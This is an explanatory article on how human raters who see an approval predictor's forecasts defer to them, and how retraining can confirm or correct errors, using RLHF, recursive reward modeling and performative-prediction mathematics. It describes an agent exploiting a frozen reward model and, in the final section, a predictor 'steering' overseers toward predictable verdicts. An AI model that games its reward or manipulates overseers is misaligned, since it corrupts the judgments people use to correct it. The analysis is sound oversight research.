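# Feedback loops when overseers defer to models trained to predict their approval

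## How a model that predicts approval comes to advise the people it predicts

Developers of AI systems pay people to judge the systems' outputs, for example by choosing the better of two answers, rating a summary out of ten, or deciding whether a reply breaks a safety rule. They use these judgments to train another model to predict how the same people would judge new outputs. Because the predictions cost less than human judgments, developers can use them in place of human judges. They can also show the predictions to the judges as advice. This creates a feedback loop, because the judges then see the model's predictions while making the judgments used to train it further.

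Suppose a rater is scoring a chatbot's answer to a question about a tax deadline, and the screen shows a predicted rating of 8 out of 10. The answer reads well and she has forty more to rate, so she enters 8. The company stores this as a human rating, and next month its engineers retrain the prediction model on data that include it. Suppose also that the deadline in the answer is wrong, and that without the prediction she would have looked it up and given a 3. The data then contain an 8 that should have been a 3, and the model's prediction appears to have been correct.

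The case is invented, but researchers have long documented its central step in recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products from people's past ratings. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) showed users predicted ratings for items they were rating. The users tended to rate toward the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. They could detect systems that manipulated predictions, but that ability may not help when a model is simply mistaken. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) describes how the distorted ratings then contaminate the system's input and give it an inaccurate picture of users' preferences.

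### What the predictor learns from

An *overseer* is a person, such as a rater, annotator or auditor, whose judgment developers use to train, grade or approve an AI system. Overseers' judgments influence language models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), a model trained only on large amounts of text tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones, and RLHF is the dominant way to correct this.

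*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and train a *reward model* on them. Finally, they score the language model's answers with the reward model and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. In the usual set-up no overseer ever supplies that number. Overseers see two answers to the same prompt and pick one, and the developers fit the scores so that the differences between them match the picks. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the forecast probability that an overseer prefers A is

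$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. During training, the penalty for each recorded choice is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had assigned to it. With A two points ahead, the penalty is 0.13 if the overseer picks A and 2.13 if she picks B. Training therefore changes the model most when the overseer makes a choice it had rated unlikely, while a choice it already favoured does little except make it more confident.

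Some developers instead collect scores on a scale, as in the tax example. An *approval predictor* is any model that learns from overseers' past judgments to predict their future ones. Reward models are the most common kind.

The rater's *unaided judgment* is what she would have said without seeing the number, and her *advised judgment* is what she says after seeing it. Ordinarily nobody observes both, but *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI scoring for teaching videos, recorded both. Twelve experts from universities in Taiwan scored each video on ten dimensions without seeing the AI's scores, then scored it again with AI scores displayed. Some of the displayed scores were deliberate, unmarked errors, at least two points away from the AI's real score. The experts had instructions to verify the displayed scores and not copy them. This is an easier test than the tax rater faces, because the experts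 had already written down their own scores and could compare them with the AI's.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. It can lead a person to follow wrong advice, as the tax rater does, or to miss a fault that the machine did not flag. For instance, someone who checks only the sentences a tool has highlighted may miss a false one that it did not highlight. Both kinds of error are recorded in the training data as approval.

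*Over-reliance* means following a model when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means overruling or ignoring it when it is right. Both reduce accuracy, but over-reliance also makes the model's mistakes look like human opinion. How far people defer depends partly on what the screen shows them, and the experiments vary a good deal.

### The loop, and three versions of it

Laid out in order, the process runs like this:

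1. Overseers judge a batch of items unaided.
2. Developers train an approval predictor on those judgments.
3. For the next batch, the interface shows the predictor's forecast beside each item.
4. Overseers judge that batch with the forecast in view.
5. Developers retrain the predictor on data that now include the advised judgments, and return to step 3.

In the tax example, the first raters liked fluent answers and few of them checked dates, so the predictor learned to forecast high ratings for fluent answers. If the rater at step 4 enters 3, the forecast is five points too high, and retraining lowers forecasts for similar answers. If she enters 8, the error is zero. The loop is then *self-confirming*, meaning that a wrong prediction has led the rater to give the score that makes it look right. If she enters 6, only two points of the error are recorded, and retraining can correct that part,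 though more slowly.

The same thing happens to the evidence developers use to check the predictor. They commonly test a reward model by measuring how often it agrees with human ratings kept out of its training. If the raters had already seen the forecasts, a high score may mean that the model is accurate or that the raters deferred to it, and developers cannot tell which from the score alone.

The harm a wrong forecast can do depends on how the overseer's judgment is used afterwards. With *advice only*, overseers see the forecasts, but nobody trains a model on the resulting judgments. For example, an auditor might read an AI assessment before signing off on a system. A bad forecast may lead her to the wrong verdict, and that verdict may do harm, but the error doesn't make the predictor worse.

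*Advice plus retraining* also trains the model on the resulting scores. An error can then spread beyond the item where it began, because the 8 shifts the model's forecasts for every similar answer. Ordinary practice already comes close to this. The training data for *RoboJudge* (2026), a model that judges AI-generated video for robotics, began with scores that three commercial models proposed for each video. Human annotators reviewed the average of the three, corrected it where they saw a mistake, and wrote notes citing what was visible on screen. The new judge then learned from the corrected scores. The developers give cost as a reason for this method, since the pool of videos was large. The loop stayed open because this was a single pass and the models that proposed the scores were different from the one that learned from the corrections. It would close if the new judge proposed the scores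 for the next batch, which would be an obvious way to save money.

In the full version, *advice, retraining and optimisation*, developers also train another AI system to score well on the predictor, as RLHF does. Training then searches for the predictor's errors, because an answer that the predictor overrates is an easy way to a high score. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a demonstration from Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and used it to train a new game-playing agent from scratch. Over time, the agent's score from the reward model rose while its real game score fell sharply. As a remedy, Leike and colleagues discuss collecting human feedback throughout training, so that users can spot the exploit and correct it. This works if the user judges the behaviour for herself, but she is less likely to correct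 it if the interface first shows her the reward model's high score for it.

This problem resembles two better-known ones. In sycophancy, the user influences the model. The assistant shifts its answer toward an opinion the user has already expressed, for example by praising an argument because the user claims to like it. When developers train a model on its own text, its output becomes training data directly, whereas here a person provides every label, so the labels look like independent evidence.

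### A loop that somebody designed

The circularity began as a proposal by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who wanted people to be able to keep overseeing AI systems that were becoming more capable than they were. He started with the approval-directed agent, which he described in *Approval directed agents*, an essay on the website Arbital. In the essay, a human called Hugh oversees an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate.

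Christiano expected such an agent to be safer than one that pursues its own goal. But he also thought that because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both himself and Hugh, the weaker of the two would limit the quality of the decisions. If Hugh were mediocre at chess, for example, even a brilliant chess program would play the moves he thinks are good.

One way to raise the limit on Arthur's performance is to make Hugh a better judge, and Arthur can help with that. In *Approval-directed behavior works best when the overseer is very smart* (2014), Christiano proposed that while Hugh evaluates an action, "Hugh can consult Arthur." Arthur's advice is itself an action, so Hugh oversees that too, again with Arthur's help, and so on without end. Hugh doesn't have to carry out every step. Each time Arthur proposes an action, the real Hugh rates it with some probability, and his ratings train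 a model of his judgments. Christiano called this process bootstrapping, because as Arthur improves, Hugh and Arthur together judge better, and Arthur learns from a more capable overseer.

This setup includes all five steps of the loop described above. By design, Hugh gets advice before he rates an action. His ratings train the model of his approval, and Arthur chooses its actions to score well on that model. Arthur could advise Hugh by running a calculation or pointing out a consequence he had overlooked, and Christiano did not suggest that it should simply display a forecast of Hugh's verdict. But Arthur picks the reply it expects Hugh to rate highly, and when Hugh asks whether an action is good, that may be the reply he already leans toward.

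Leike and colleagues built on the same idea in 2018 under the name *recursive reward modeling*. Developers train an agent $A_1$ on a user's feedback. $A_1$ then helps the user evaluate a more capable agent $A_2$, $A_2$ helps with $A_3$, and so on. One of their examples is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the flow of the prose, and the user relies on their reports to give feedback. Each helper's task is easier than writing the novel. A plot summary also gives the user material to reason from, whereas a predicted score of 8 gives her only a conclusion to accept or reject. An assessment of the prose's flow is closer to such a conclusion. Google DeepMind's researchers included recursive assistance in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), though they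 planned to put most of their effort into debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge.

There is a good case for helping overseers, because people working alone struggle to find every bug in a codebase or every false statement in a long essay, and a model trained on their ratings may learn to make the mistakes they miss. In OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators who saw eight model-written critiques of each summary found 50% more flaws than a control group. When people had written a summary to mislead, critiques raised the share of evaluators who spotted the intended flaw from 27% to 45%. More than half still missed it, on a task that OpenAI did not consider difficult for humans. But if better judgments train a better assistant, that assistant can give overseers better help in the next round, so the loop can spread corrections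 as well as errors.

This works only if the overseer still adds information that the model lacks. An overseer who just copies the model's predicted ratings adds none, no matter how many they copy.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested an AI fact-checker on 1,918 sentences. It rated 87.7% of them correctly, against 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right 60.5% of the time and the humans 71.3%. Giving those sentences to the humans and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The humans worked without AI help. Had they seen the AI's labels and copied them, their accuracy on the 280 sentences would also have been 60.5%, and the gain would have vanished. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes the same point, that a rater whom the AI has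 "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer, which could cancel the benefit of having a human there.

Recursive schemes also make the condition harder to meet over time. Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a shrinking share of the evaluation with each round. They leave open whether one agent's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the next or whether training can dampen them. OpenAI hoped that assistants would eventually do all the cognitive labour of evaluation, so that people could concentrate on communicating their preferences. People would then still contribute something only they can supply, provided they state their preferences before seeing an approval predictor's forecast of them.

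Some researchers knowingly accept the risk of deferring to AI. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that refusing to defer will become uncompetitive and then infeasible as AI systems improve. It also argues that the first systems people rely on need not be perfect if they are good enough to make their successors more trustworthy. The author is fairly confident that some starting point allows this self-improvement, but unsure how hard it is to reach. A 2026 reply to Christiano, *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, is less hopeful. It keeps the idea of an agent that acts on imagined approval but rejects his training scheme as a dead end, and it raises the problem of what happens when the learned substitute for the human diverges from the truth.

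Christiano considered careless overseers a mild problem. In the Arbital essay, he imagined an apathetic Hugh who rates actions superficially. The resulting agent would behave lackadaisically, and people would soon notice. But to notice, they need judgment that Arthur hasn't shaped. The essay partly addresses this by suggesting that when the stakes are high, Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him directly, even if Arthur has already predicted his answer correctly. Under bootstrapping, though, Hugh may use Arthur's help to answer.

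## Mathematical models of the loop: when it corrects an error and when it confirms one

Machine-learning researchers call a prediction performative when it changes what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) introduced this usage and gives the example of a bank loan. A bank that expects an applicant to default charges her more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

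Acting on a prediction can also make it wrong. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) contrasts two kinds of hospital model. One forecasts which patients will soon be readmitted, so staff follow up with those patients and keep some of them out of hospital. The other forecasts death, and doctors who believe it may withdraw the treatment that was keeping the patient alive, which would make the forecast come true. A self-confirming loop between overseers and a model that predicts their approval resembles the second case.

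### Stable points

Developers usually retrain a model when its data change. Perdomo and colleagues studied where repeated retraining leads when the model itself causes the change, as an approval predictor does when overseers see its forecasts. A *stable point* is a predictor that retraining no longer changes, because the judgments it causes match its forecasts.

A stable predictor can still mislead. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose chance of heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the chance is 60% when the forecast is an uninformative 50%, and each further point on the forecast adds 0.3 points to the chance. A forecast of 60% then raises the chance to 63%. Retraining moves the forecast to 63%, which raises the chance to 63.9%, and the process settles at about 64.3%. The forecast now matches the chance of heads exactly, but only because the forecast has changed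 that chance. A stable predictor also doesn't always have the smallest error. In this example a higher forecast would have a smaller one, for reasons the next section explains.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the forecasts. For a predictor trained on squared error, weakly enough means that the data move by less than one point for every point the forecast moves. If the data respond more strongly, retraining may never settle. Some cases have no stable point. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is a half or more, and 1 whenever it is lower, retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Other cases have several stable points, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

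### Hardt's stable signal

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote the original paper, returned in July 2026 to the case where the model's influence is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that the average label for an item has two parts:

$$\text{average label} = \alpha f^* + \beta f$$

Here $f$ is the deployed model's forecast and $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, the part of the label that does not depend on the model. The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give the strength of each. In his example, a platform predicts how long people will watch a video. The stable signal is the video's quality. The forecast also affects watch time, because the platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times.

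A predictor trained on squared error forecasts the average label for each kind of item. After the next retraining, the forecast is therefore

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t$$

The stable point is $\alpha f^*/(1-\beta)$, and each retraining multiplies the predictor's distance from it by $\beta$. If $\beta$ lies between −1 and 1, that distance shrinks toward zero whichever predictor the developers started with.

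The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be above zero, so that some part of the label is independent of the model. Developers also need enough data to learn the average label for every kind of item, and a predictor flexible enough to match those averages. The model may change how often each kind of item appears in the data, but every kind must still appear.

If $\beta$ is 1 or more, plain retraining diverges. Hardt's remedy is regularization, a penalty on large predictions that developers ordinarily add to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data. A penalty of strength $\delta$ divides the right-hand side by $1+\delta$, so retraining converges as long as $\beta$ is between $-(1+\delta)$ and $1+\delta$. With $\beta = 1.5$ and $\delta = 1$, the distance shrinks by a quarter each round. The predictions come out on the wrong scale, but they still rank the videos by quality, and anyone who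 knows $\beta$ can convert them back.

The same equation holds for yes/no labels if the forecast shifts the log-odds of a "yes" linearly and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the forecast probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses that penalty, so the result can apply to reward models trained on pairwise choices as well as to predictors of numerical scores.

### Overseers who give the forecast a fixed weight

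Hardt does not discuss overseers. Applying his equation to them is this reference's own step, as are the worked numbers in the rest of this section. Let the *deference weight* $w$ be the share of an advised judgment that comes from the model, from 0 if the overseer ignores the forecast to 1 if she copies it. If her unaided judgment is $u$, then

$$\text{advised judgment} = (1-w)\,u + w f$$

This is Hardt's equation with $f^* = u$, $\alpha = 1-w$ and $\beta = w$. Because the two weights add up to one, the stable point is exactly $u$. In the coin example, the forecast was added to the coin's own bias, which exaggerated the result. An overseer who takes a weighted average instead puts less weight on her own view as she puts more on the forecast. So for any $w$ below 1, retraining brings the predictor back to her unaided judgment, even without a penalty.

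Suppose an answer deserves a 5, which is what the overseer would give it unaided. The screen shows 8, and $w$ is 0.8.

| Round | Forecast shown | Advised judgment | Visible disagreement | True error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.00 | 7.40 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 7.40 | 6.92 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| 3 | 6.92 | 6.54 | 0.38 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 6.54 | 6.23 | 0.31 | 1.54 |

The error shrinks by a fifth each round, so an overseer who gives the model's forecast a weight of $w = 0.8$ still corrects it in the end. But developers who check the predictor against her ratings see a disagreement of only 0.6 in the first round, when the forecast is off by 3. Visible disagreement is always $1-w$ times the true error, so at $w = 0.95$ it would be 0.15, and the predictor would look almost perfect.

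The loop also corrects the error most slowly when the predictor looks best. The error halves in just over three rounds at $w = 0.8$, about 14 at 0.95 and 69 at 0.99. For a company that retrains monthly, 69 rounds is nearly six years, and few predictors will stay in service that long.

At $w = 1$ the equation becomes $f_{t+1} = f_t$, so every predictor is a stable point, however wrong it is. Hardt's theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires $\alpha > 0$, but he also finds that language models trained entirely on their own output do not change. Accurate predictors stay the same too, so developers cannot tell them from inaccurate ones by watching for change.

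The weight $w$ combines *usage*, how often people use the predictions, with *adherence*, how closely they follow them. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024) treat the two separately in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*. An overseer who copies the forecast on four items in five and ignores it on the rest has the same average effect as one who always gives it a weight of 0.8. In simulations, Veprikov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a regression model on data in which its own predictions replaced some of the original values. With full usage and exact adherence, the measured error fell toward zero because the model was increasingly evaluated against its own predictions. With 10% usage and looser adherence, the error stayed about the same.

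For a reward model, the average of the overseers' unaided preference and the model's forecast is taken on the log-odds scale. Suppose overseers would prefer answer A 27% of the time unaided, the model forecasts 88%, and the forecast has a weight of 0.8. Overseers then prefer A 80% of the time in the first round. If each round's result becomes the model's next forecast, the rate falls to 71% in the second round and 63% in the third.

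Two ordinary engineering choices make the correction worse. The first is keeping old labels. Hardt shows that errors fade much more slowly when developers add new data to a growing pool than when they train on the latest batch alone. Suppose the predictor learned its 8 from one batch of labels, and each round adds another batch of the same size. After ten retrainings with $w = 0.8$, the error is still about 2.0, compared with 0.3 if developers use only the latest batch.

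The other choice is a routine penalty on large predictions. With $\delta = 0.1$ and no deference, the predictor would forecast 4.5 for the answer that deserves 5. With $w = 0.8$, it settles at 3.3, because overseers partly copy the shrunken forecast and the next retraining shrinks it again. The same penalty prevents runaway predictions on Hardt's platform, but here predictions would not run away without it, so it makes them less accurate.

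### Measuring deference from two retrainings

In practice, developers don't know $w$ and can't infer it from an average rating alone. An average of 7.4 under a displayed 8 could come from overseers who would rate the item 7.4 on their own and ignore the display, from overseers who would rate it 5 and defer with a weight of 0.8, or from overseers who would rate it 2 and defer with a weight of 0.9. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that if a model always gives the same forecast for the same item, data collected under that model alone cannot in general separate the effect of the forecast from the effect of the item. To estimate $w$, developers need some variation in the displayed score and a record of it.

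Retraining supplies variation, because the same kind of answer gets a different forecast each time. In Hardt's equation, each change in the forecast is $\beta$ times the change before it. In the example the forecasts run 8, 7.4, 6.92, so

$$w = \frac{6.92 - 7.4}{7.4 - 8} = \frac{-0.48}{-0.6} = 0.8$$

With $w$ known, the unaided judgment follows:

$$u = \frac{7.4 - 0.8 \times 8}{1 - 0.8} = \frac{1}{0.2} = 5$$

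After two retrainings the predictor is still nearly two points too high, but the developers can already calculate the value it is converging to and set it there without more retraining. With Hardt's general formula, they can do this for all items at once. A later section considers using the formula to check working systems.

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the forecasts. If sampling error had made the last forecast 7.0 instead of 6.92, the calculation would give a deference weight of 0.67 and an unaided judgment of 6.2. An error of 0.08 in the forecast would thus produce an error of 1.2 in the estimated unaided judgment. Averaging over thousands of items would help. Nothing helps at $w = 1$, because the forecasts don't change and the formula divides zero by zero.

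### When the screen shows a verdict

So far the correction has depended on overseers seeing a number and moving part of the way toward it. Suppose instead that the screen shows only "approve" or "reject", according to whether the predictor expects more than half of overseers to approve. With probability $w$ an overseer copies the verdict. Otherwise she judges for herself, and approves with probability $p$. When the screen shows "approve", the share who approve is

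$$w + (1-w)\,p$$

Retraining keeps the verdict if this share is above one half, which happens when

$$p > \frac{\tfrac12 - w}{1 - w}$$

If $w$ is above one half, the right-hand side is negative and the condition always holds. Take $w = 0.6$ and $p = 0.1$. Nine in ten overseers would reject this answer if they judged it without seeing the prediction. But 60% copy the "approve" on their screens, and a tenth of the remaining 40% approve on their own judgment, so total approval is 64%. The retrained predictor then forecasts 64% approval and shows "approve" again, which produces the same result in every later round.

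A wrong "reject" persists in the same way, so each item keeps its first verdict. Lower deference narrows the range of items affected without eliminating it. At $w = 0.3$, an item keeps its first verdict if its unaided approval is between 29% and 71%. Perdomo and colleagues' alternating example also has a cut-off at one half, but it has no stable point because the outcome contradicts the forecast, whereas here overseers copy the forecast and there are two stable points.

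The problem arises because the screen rounds 64% to "approve", which hides the doubt that would have driven the correction. If it had shown "64%" and overseers had averaged that figure with their own view, approval would have fallen to 42% in the next round and 29% in the one after, and continued toward 10%.

Developers can cause the same failure with numerical scores by taking the median. Suppose the predictor shows raters an 8, four of them copy it, and a fifth enters 5. Training on the mean, 7.4, lowers the prediction, while training on the median, 8, leaves it unchanged. When most raters copy the prediction, a median or majority vote discards the only independent rating, although both are common-sense ways to discard careless ones.

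*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a related loop in a recommender. Each positive decision raised the chance of a positive outcome by 20%, each negative decision lowered it by 20%, and the model retrained on the outcomes. The model began with no bias, but after about 10,000 steps it had settled at an error of roughly 0.2, too high for one group of users and too low for another. So a cut-off can create an error as well as preserve one. This also happens in the overseer model, where an answer with 60% unaided approval gets a correct "approve" but ends up with a forecast of 84%.

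A verdict does make $w$ easier to measure, because two nearly identical answers on either side of the cut-off get opposite verdicts, and the jump in approval between them equals $w$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues list discrete predictions among the conditions that let developers recover a prediction's effect from ordinary records.

### When deference is highest on the hardest items

A single $w$ for all items is unrealistic, because people probably rely on a forecast most when they have the least idea of the answer. Hardt's equation still works if $\beta$ varies from item to item, and the loop then corrects errors on each kind of item at its own rate.

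Suppose $w$ is 0.3 for answers that raters can easily check and 0.95 for those they can't, and that the predictor starts three points too high on both. After five retrainings, the error is below 0.01 on the easy answers and 2.3 on the hard ones. By then, raters' scores on the hard answers differ from the predictor's by about 0.1. In the first round, the disagreement is 2.1 on the easy answers and 0.15 on the hard ones, so a developer who looks for faults where people disagree with the predictor will focus on the easy answers, even though the error lasts longer on the hard ones.

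The two-step estimate can mislead in the same way. If developers pool equal numbers of easy and hard answers, Hardt's formula gives a deference weight of 0.30, although the average is about 0.63. The formula depends most on the items whose forecasts move most, where people defer least. Developers would have to estimate the weight separately for each kind of item, and on the hard ones the forecasts may move too little to measure.

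Regularization also no longer preserves the order of the scores, which had made it attractive even though it distorts them. With $\delta = 0.1$, a hard answer worth 8 settles at a score of 2.7 and an easy answer worth 4 settles at 3.5. The predictor now scores the worse answer higher, and an AI system trained to score well on it would learn to favor that answer too.

### When overseers adopt the model's standard

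Both failures so far leave the overseer's own opinion intact, and she would still give the right score if someone covered the screen. But people who see a model's ratings every day may come to share its standard. Let her unaided judgment move toward the forecast by a fraction $\lambda$ of the gap each round:

$$u_{t+1} = u_t + \lambda\,(f_t - u_t)$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$ and the earlier numbers, the forecast falls from 8 to 7.4 in the first round while her unaided judgment rises from 5 to 5.3. In the next round they reach 6.98 and 5.51. The forecast always covers a fifth of the gap and her judgment a tenth of it, so the forecast travels twice as far and they meet at 6. There the overseer and the predictor agree completely, with a permanent error of 1. In general the error that remains is

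$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - w + \lambda}$$

times the original one. At $w = 0.95$ two thirds of it would survive, and the answer would settle at 7.

This failure is hard to detect. The gap now closes by 30% a round instead of 20%, so the predictor seems to be improving faster. The two-step estimate gives a deference weight of 0.7 and an unaided judgment of 6. Hardt warns that the ratio of successive changes no longer isolates $\beta$ when the stable signal is also moving. Once the process has finished, hiding the forecast would not expose the error, because the overseer would also give a 6 unaided. Any score on which she and the predictor agree is now a stable point, and the starting values determine which one they reach.

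The figure of 0.1 is invented, but there is some evidence for the drift itself. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which biased AI writing assistants shifted users' opinions on the topic they were writing about. In the paper's own model, users pick their favourite from several generated outputs, developers train the next model on the picks, and users' tastes drift toward what the new model produces. When the picks are the only training data, any distinct output that starts with a large enough lead eventually becomes the only one produced, and users' tastes settle on it. If developers mix in enough outside data each round, the system settles into the same state wherever it starts.

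Outside data would also correct errors in the scoring example. If a fixed share of the training labels came from people who had looked up the correct answer, 5 would again be the only stable point, because those labels would keep pulling the overseer and the predictor away from any other score they had agreed on. Even a small share would be enough, but the scores would take longer to reach 5.

Memory can also prevent retraining from settling. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) gives an example in which each new outcome depends on the previous outcome as well as on the current model. Successive models then move further and further apart, even though the model's influence on outcomes is weak enough that retraining would settle without memory. That can't happen to the overseer above because her weights add up to one, so she ends up agreeing with the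 model on the wrong score.

### Noise, changing tasks and differences between overseers

The analysis so far treats each round's average rating as exact, but each batch is only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues prove that with large enough samples and weak enough influence, retraining ends up close to a stable point and stays there. The more people defer, the further the forecast strays from that point. If sampling error in each round's average has a standard deviation of 0.3, the forecast will vary around the right score with a standard deviation of 0.5 at $w = 0.8$ and almost 1 at $w = 0.95$. At $w = 1$ nothing corrects the sampling errors, so they accumulate. In practice, then, a predictor that everyone copies would drift away from its first error instead of staying there, and people would continue to agree with it.

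Tasks also change, as when new kinds of question arrive or a company revises its rules. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine such outside changes with those the model causes. The stable point then moves, and retraining can follow it if it moves slowly but not if it jumps. Deference makes the predictor lag further behind. If the right score for some kind of answer falls by 0.1 each round, a predictor trained on unaided ratings stays 0.1 behind. At $w = 0.8$ it stays 0.5 behind, and at $w = 0.95$ it stays 2 points behind, but the visible disagreement is 0.1 in every case.

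Overseers also differ from one another. Suppose a careful rater would give an answer 3 and defers to the model's forecast with a weight of 0.2, while a hurried one would give it 7 and defers with a weight of 0.9. Their average opinion is 5, but retraining settles at 3.4, because the careful rater puts eight times as much of her own view into the labels. This is welcome if the people who resist the forecast are the ones who check, but less so if they are merely stubborn. With generative models, differences between the people choosing outputs raise a further problem. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that retraining on their choices alone is unstable under small errors in the reward, and that mixing in reference data restores stability.

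The largest omission from Hardt's equation is whether a judgment is correct. The equation leads back to the overseers' unaided judgment, which the example assumed was correct. If overseers working alone would give the wrong tax deadline a high score, a loop that works perfectly will restore that mistake. The equation also keeps every advised judgment between the overseer's view and the model's, but people with good advice sometimes judge better than either they or the model would alone.

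*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) gives the closest published account of the loop. In it, a firm trains each model on decisions that people made with the previous model's help. How well people perform with a model's advice depends on the model's quality. The next model improves if they do better than the current one and deteriorates if they do worse. The process stops when people with advice perform exactly as well as the model, which can happen at several levels of quality, some much worse than others. A firm that judges its model only by how well it matches human decisions cannot tell which level it has reached.

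To estimate part of this curve, Sühr and colleagues asked 1,408 people to solve knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that stays under a weight limit. Some participants saw suggestions from one of six models of varying quality. People who saw suggestions worth 72% of the best possible value achieved 89% themselves, and those who saw suggestions worth 92% achieved just under 93%. A model that started anywhere in that range would therefore improve to about 92%, slightly above the 91% that people achieved without help.

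These participants evidently did not defer much to bad advice, since a model 20 points better raised their own results by only about 3 points. But the screen showed them the values of their own solution and the suggested one, and raters of chatbot answers have no such figures. Even so, some participants submitted solutions worse than the suggestion. The climb to 92% is an extrapolation, because no model learned from the people it had advised. Sühr and colleagues trained all six models on optimal solutions to save the cost of repeated rounds.

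## What a predictor gains when its forecasts are believed

In the cases discussed so far, wrong forecasts lasted only because overseers copied them, and training did not favour them over correct ones. A worse problem would be *steering*, in which a predictor scores better by moving people toward judgments that are easier to forecast. Whether training rewards steering depends on how developers score the predictor and how they use the scores.

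### Public forecasts that still come true

Economists raised the underlying problem long before machine learning. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a public forecast can still come true if outcomes respond to it without sudden jumps. Herbert Simon separately proved the same for election forecasts that year.

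Suppose overseers are shown a forecast of the percentage of them who will approve an answer. Actual approval can't be lower than a forecast of 0% or higher than a forecast of 100%. As the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, actual approval therefore starts at or above it and ends at or below it, so the two must be equal at some point. A forecast at that point is *self-consistent* and is also a stable point of retraining.

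In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) shows that developers can find self-consistent forecasts efficiently. This holds even if a small change in the forecast makes the outcome jump, as long as the predictor may choose at random between nearby forecasts. But he also shows that a self-consistent forecast can have the largest expected error of any available forecast.

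### Why a confident forecast can score better

A *scoring rule* grades a forecast once the outcome is known. It is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. This definition assumes that the forecast does not affect the outcome. The Brier score is a proper rule equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the overseer approves and 0.49 if she rejects.

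Suppose half of overseers would approve an answer unaided, and they give the forecast a weight of $w = 0.8$. If the screen shows a forecast $q$, the share who approve is

$$a = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8q = 0.1 + 0.8q$$

The expected Brier loss has two parts:

$$a(1-a) + (q-a)^2$$

The first part is large when overseers are evenly split and small when nearly all of them give the same verdict. The second part is the squared difference between the forecast and the approval it produces.

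| Forecast shown | Approval produced | Loss from split opinion | Loss from the gap | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.250 |
| 70% | 66% | 0.224 | 0.002 | 0.226 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.148 | 0.006 | 0.154 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The only self-consistent forecast, 50%, has the highest loss. A forecast of 100% is ten points too high, but its loss is lower because it leads nine in ten overseers to approve the answer. A forecast of 0% does equally well by leading nine in ten to reject it. The score therefore rewards making overseers predictable, whether they approve or reject.

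If opinion leans slightly one way, the best-scoring forecast exaggerates the lean. Suppose 55% of overseers would approve one answer unaided and 45% would approve another. With $w$ still at 0.8, the best-scoring forecasts are 100% and 0%, and they produce approval of 91% and 9%. Ordinary retraining would have returned approval to 55% and 45%.

The exaggeration is milder when people defer less. For $w$ below one half, the best forecast multiplies the distance of unaided approval from 50% by

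$$\frac{1-w}{1-2w}$$

until it reaches 0% or 100%. If unaided approval is 60%, the best forecast is 63% at $w = 0.2$ and 80% at $w = 0.4$. The coin in the previous section works the same way. Its stable forecast of 64.3% has an expected loss of 0.230, while a forecast of 75% makes heads come up 67.5% of the time and has a loss of 0.225.

The logarithmic penalty used for reward models is also proper, and it has the same weakness. Its penalty for being certain and wrong is too large for a forecast of 100% to be the best choice. But in the example with evenly split overseers, the best forecast is still about 96%, which produces 87% approval and lowers the expected penalty from 0.69 to 0.46.

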